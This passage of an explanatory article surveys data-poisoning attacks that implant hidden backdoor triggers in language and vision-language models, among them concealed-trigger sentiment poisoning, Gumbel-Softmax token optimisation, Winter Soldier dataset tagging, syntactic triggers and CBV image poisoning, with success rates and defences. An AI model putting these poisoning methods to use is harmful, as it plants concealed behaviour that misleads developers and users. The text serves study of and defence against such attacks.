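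The attacker starts with negative sentences that contain the film's title and labels them "positive". The program then replaces tokens until none of the title's tokens remain. Wallace and colleagues added 50 of these poisoned examples to 67,439 training examples, a poisoning rate of 0.07%, and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the combined data. They tested the model on 100 negative sentences about the film.

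The attack succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 100% when the poisons contained the title. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 points from 94.8%. Hiding the trigger roughly halved the success rate, whereas in Saha and colleagues' attack on images it lowered the rate by at most five points. But the image attacker knew the victim's network, of which only the last layer was retrained, while the text attacker did not know the victim's weights.

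The text poisons are also easier to recognise than the hidden-trigger images, which had correct labels and looked natural. One contains the words "j youth delicious; a stagger to extent". Another is oddly worded and ends with "is a big fat waste of time", although its label is "positive".

Wallace and colleagues also tried to make a language model write negative text after the words "Apple iPhone". They fine-tuned the model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and judged 100 of its outputs by hand. With 150 poisons that did not contain the phrase, nearly 20% of the outputs were negative. These poisons read more naturally, because some replaced the product's name with an invented one such as "Microsoft iPad".

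The attack made a translation model translate the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" more than 40% of the time, using 150 poisoned training examples, some of them duplicates. These examples could still contain the word "coffee", so they hid only part of the trigger.

Wallace and colleagues tested three defences on the sentiment task:

- Stopping training early limits the attack because the model learns the backdoor more slowly than the ordinary task. They showed this only for poisons that contained the title. A developer who does not know about the attack also cannot tell when to stop.
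- Ranking the training sentences by perplexity brings some of the oddly worded poisons to the top. After checking 622 of 6,970 sentences, a reader would find 18 of the 50 poisons, about four times as many as by chance. Many genuine reviews are oddly worded too, which makes the rest hard to find.
- Ranking the sentences by their distance in feature space from misclassified reviews of the film found 42 poisons after 1,555 sentences. This works better, but the developer must already know which phrase is the trigger.

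Before the model was trained on them, many of the poisons were farther from the film reviews in feature space than ordinary training sentences were, so feature matching cannot fully explain why the attack works.

### Optimising probabilities instead of tokens

The attack in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* gives each position in a text one adjustable number for every token in the vocabulary. It turns these numbers into probabilities and feeds the model an average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. With 70% "dull" and 30% "slow", for example, the model receives 0.7 times the first embedding plus 0.3 times the second. The attacker can use gradient descent because the probabilities can change by small amounts, such as from 70% to 69%.

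To imitate the choice of a single token, the method uses a formula from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016):

π_j = exp((Θ_j + g_j) / T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_v + g_v) / T)

Θ_j is the adjustable number for token j, g_j is random noise and T is a setting called the temperature. The formula produces a blend of tokens, with the most weight on the token that has the largest Θ_j + g_j. Picking that token outright would draw a real token at random with the intended probabilities, but that choice has no useful slope.

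Suppose the sums are 1 for "dull" and 0 for "slow". At a temperature of 1, the blend is 73% "dull", and at 0.1 it is 99.995% "dull". A low temperature therefore brings the blend close to real text. But raising the first sum by 0.1 increases the share of "dull" from 73% to 75% at a temperature of 1, and only from 99.995% to 99.998% at 0.1, so a low temperature also makes the gradients that gradient descent follows much smaller.

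This error arises because the attacker optimises blends of words that no text can produce. In the three-word example, an equal blend of "dull" and "Tuesday" lies at (0.5, 1), where the objective J is −0.375. The two words score 0 and 0.70 on their own, so the blend looks better than either word the attacker could draw from it. An attacker making an adversarial example can draw several texts and keep one that fools the model. With a poison, the attacker can recalculate how well the drawn text matches the intended gradient, but has to train a model to find out whether the poison works.

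### From marked images to marked text

Gradient matching can also help a dataset's owner find out whether someone has trained a model on it. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, first did this with images. The owner makes secret images of random noise, gives each a random label, and alters some training images so that a model trained on them associates the secret images with those labels. The training set never contains the secret images, and the altered images keep their correct labels.

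Researchers altered 0.1% of ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16, then trained four vision transformers on the altered dataset. On ten secret images, the models' first answer was the right label only 10% of the time, but the right label was among their first ten answers 87.5% of the time. A model not trained on the altered data would have a 1% chance of including each right label in its first ten answers, and about a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of doing so for at least nine of the ten images. Across the four models, the combined p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong without the altered data, was about 10⁻⁶⁰.

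The signal was much weaker when the owner guessed wrong about the victim's model or training. The right label was among the first ten answers 32.5% of the time when the two used different random alterations during training, and at most 10% of the time when the owner used a ResNet-18 and the victim used a transformer.

*Winter Soldier*, published by Bouaziz and colleagues in June 2025, adapts the method to the pre-training of language models. The secret is now a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one, five or ten random tokens. The attack uses Gumbel-Softmax to find passages whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the secret's. The owner then scatters copies of these passages through the dataset.

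Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 or 10 billion tokens. Less than 0.005% of the tokens came from poisons, and the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not differ significantly from those of clean models.

To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many response tokens are among the model's most likely choices. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 49,136 has a 20/49,136 chance, or about 0.04%, of being among the 20 most likely. If 10 of 20 response tokens are among the 20 most likely, the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻²⁹.

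The table compares this test with others on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Min-K% Prob uses the probabilities of a text's least likely tokens, which should be somewhat higher if the model trained on that text. The Z-score test checks whether the model's loss on a text is unusually low. The pairwise backdoor puts pairs of tokens from the secret prompt and response into otherwise random text.

| Method | Text tested | p-value |
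|---|---|---|
| Z-score | 1,000 training samples | 0.87 |
| Min-K% Prob | 1,000 training samples | 0.02 |
| Pairwise backdoor | 4 secrets | 0.002 |
| Min-K% Prob | 4 secrets | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Z-score | 4 secrets | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Winter Soldier | 4 secrets | 1 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |

These p-values rest on different assumptions, so they do not measure how strongly each method affects the model. The Z-score test assumes that losses follow a normal distribution, while the Winter Soldier test assumes only that the owner chose the response at random. The Winter Soldier test also needs only the model's most likely tokens, which some companies reveal, rather than the full list of probabilities. Putting the secret itself into the training data worked even better on the 360-million-parameter model, but a developer could block this method by stopping the model from repeating training text.

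The owner has to know the victim's architecture and tokeniser, train a language model to make the poisons, and add them before releasing the dataset. Poisons did transfer between models of different sizes. The harder requirement is that they survive filtering, because an existing quality classifier rated every poison as low quality. A developer who filters with that classifier would remove them all, though Bouaziz and colleagues do not report how much clean text it would also remove.

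### Why a detectable signal is not control

A dataset owner only needs the secret response to be more likely than chance and can combine weak evidence from many tokens, whereas an attacker needs the model to rank the chosen output first almost every time. In the image experiments, the same models gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ but ranked the right answer first for only one secret image in ten, an attack success rate of 10% by the usual measure. Bouaziz and colleagues show a language model producing a secret response, but their p-values do not measure how reliably it does so.

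The secret prompt is also one fixed input, like the single test image in *Witches' Brew*. "James Bond" is closer to a backdoor trigger because it has to work in sentences the attacker has never seen. *Winter Soldier* therefore shows that gradient matching can teach a language model something absent from its training text, but not that the method can implant a reusable hidden trigger.

### Sentence structure and style

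An attacker can avoid the search for tokens by using a sentence structure or a writing style as the trigger. Hidden Killer, an attack from 2021, uses sentence structure. An attacker might rewrite "The film was dull" as "When I watched it, the film was dull", do the same to other training sentences and give them all the target label. The model then learns to associate the structure with the label. The attacker needs a way to paraphrase text but doesn't need gradients, and the trigger can't be identified from any single word.

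Every poisoned sentence contains the trigger structure, so the trigger is not hidden, despite the attack's name. It is closer to an invisible trigger, such as a slight warp of an image. A developer can look for an unusual number of sentences with the same structure and label, whereas searching for "James Bond" would not find the poisons made by Wallace and colleagues. The attacker also usually has to rewrite the test input. Xue and colleagues consider such triggers less realistic than names, and their SteganoBackdoor (November 2025) uses a name as the trigger but keeps it out of the poisons.

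### Poisoning the images of a vision-language model

Some models that produce text also accept images, which an attacker can optimise pixel by pixel. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) attacks vision-language models, which caption pictures or answer questions about them. The attacker changes only the training images, not their captions, and aims to make the model describe people as dogs when a test image carries the trigger.

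The trigger is a faint pattern made by projected gradient descent on CLIP, a public model that places images and text in a shared feature space. CBV partly regenerates each training image with a diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise step by step. At every step, it pushes the image's CLIP features towards those of an image with the trigger and towards that image's description. This is feature matching again, but the diffusion model keeps the result looking like a photograph. CBV alters only the part of the picture that matters most to a surrogate classifier, and it does not add the trigger itself to the training images.

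Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, including their results for two older hidden-trigger attacks on the captioning task.

| Victim | CBV, captions | CBV, questions | Saha and colleagues' attack, captions | Sleeper Agent, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 85.8 | 84.9 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
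| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 84.1 | 83.6 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 87.7 | 85.6 | 9.5 | 10.2 |

The older attacks may do better than this with their own settings, since Guo and colleagues limited them to 300 updates, while Saha and colleagues originally used 5,000. There is also no figure for how often an unpoisoned model mentions a dog when shown the trigger. CBV's trigger is an adversarial pattern, so it might cause some mistakes without a backdoor. But replacing it with an ordinary patch gave a success rate of 78.4% on captions, so the adversarial pattern is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

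Accuracy on questions about clean images fell by one to just over three points, depending on the model. The poisoned images also differ more from the originals than their natural look suggests. Their similarity score of about 24 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 16 per pixel value, the most that many of the earlier attacks allow for any single value. Guo and colleagues argue that a poisoned image only has to look natural, not match the original, but they offer only example pictures as support and did not test this with human viewers.
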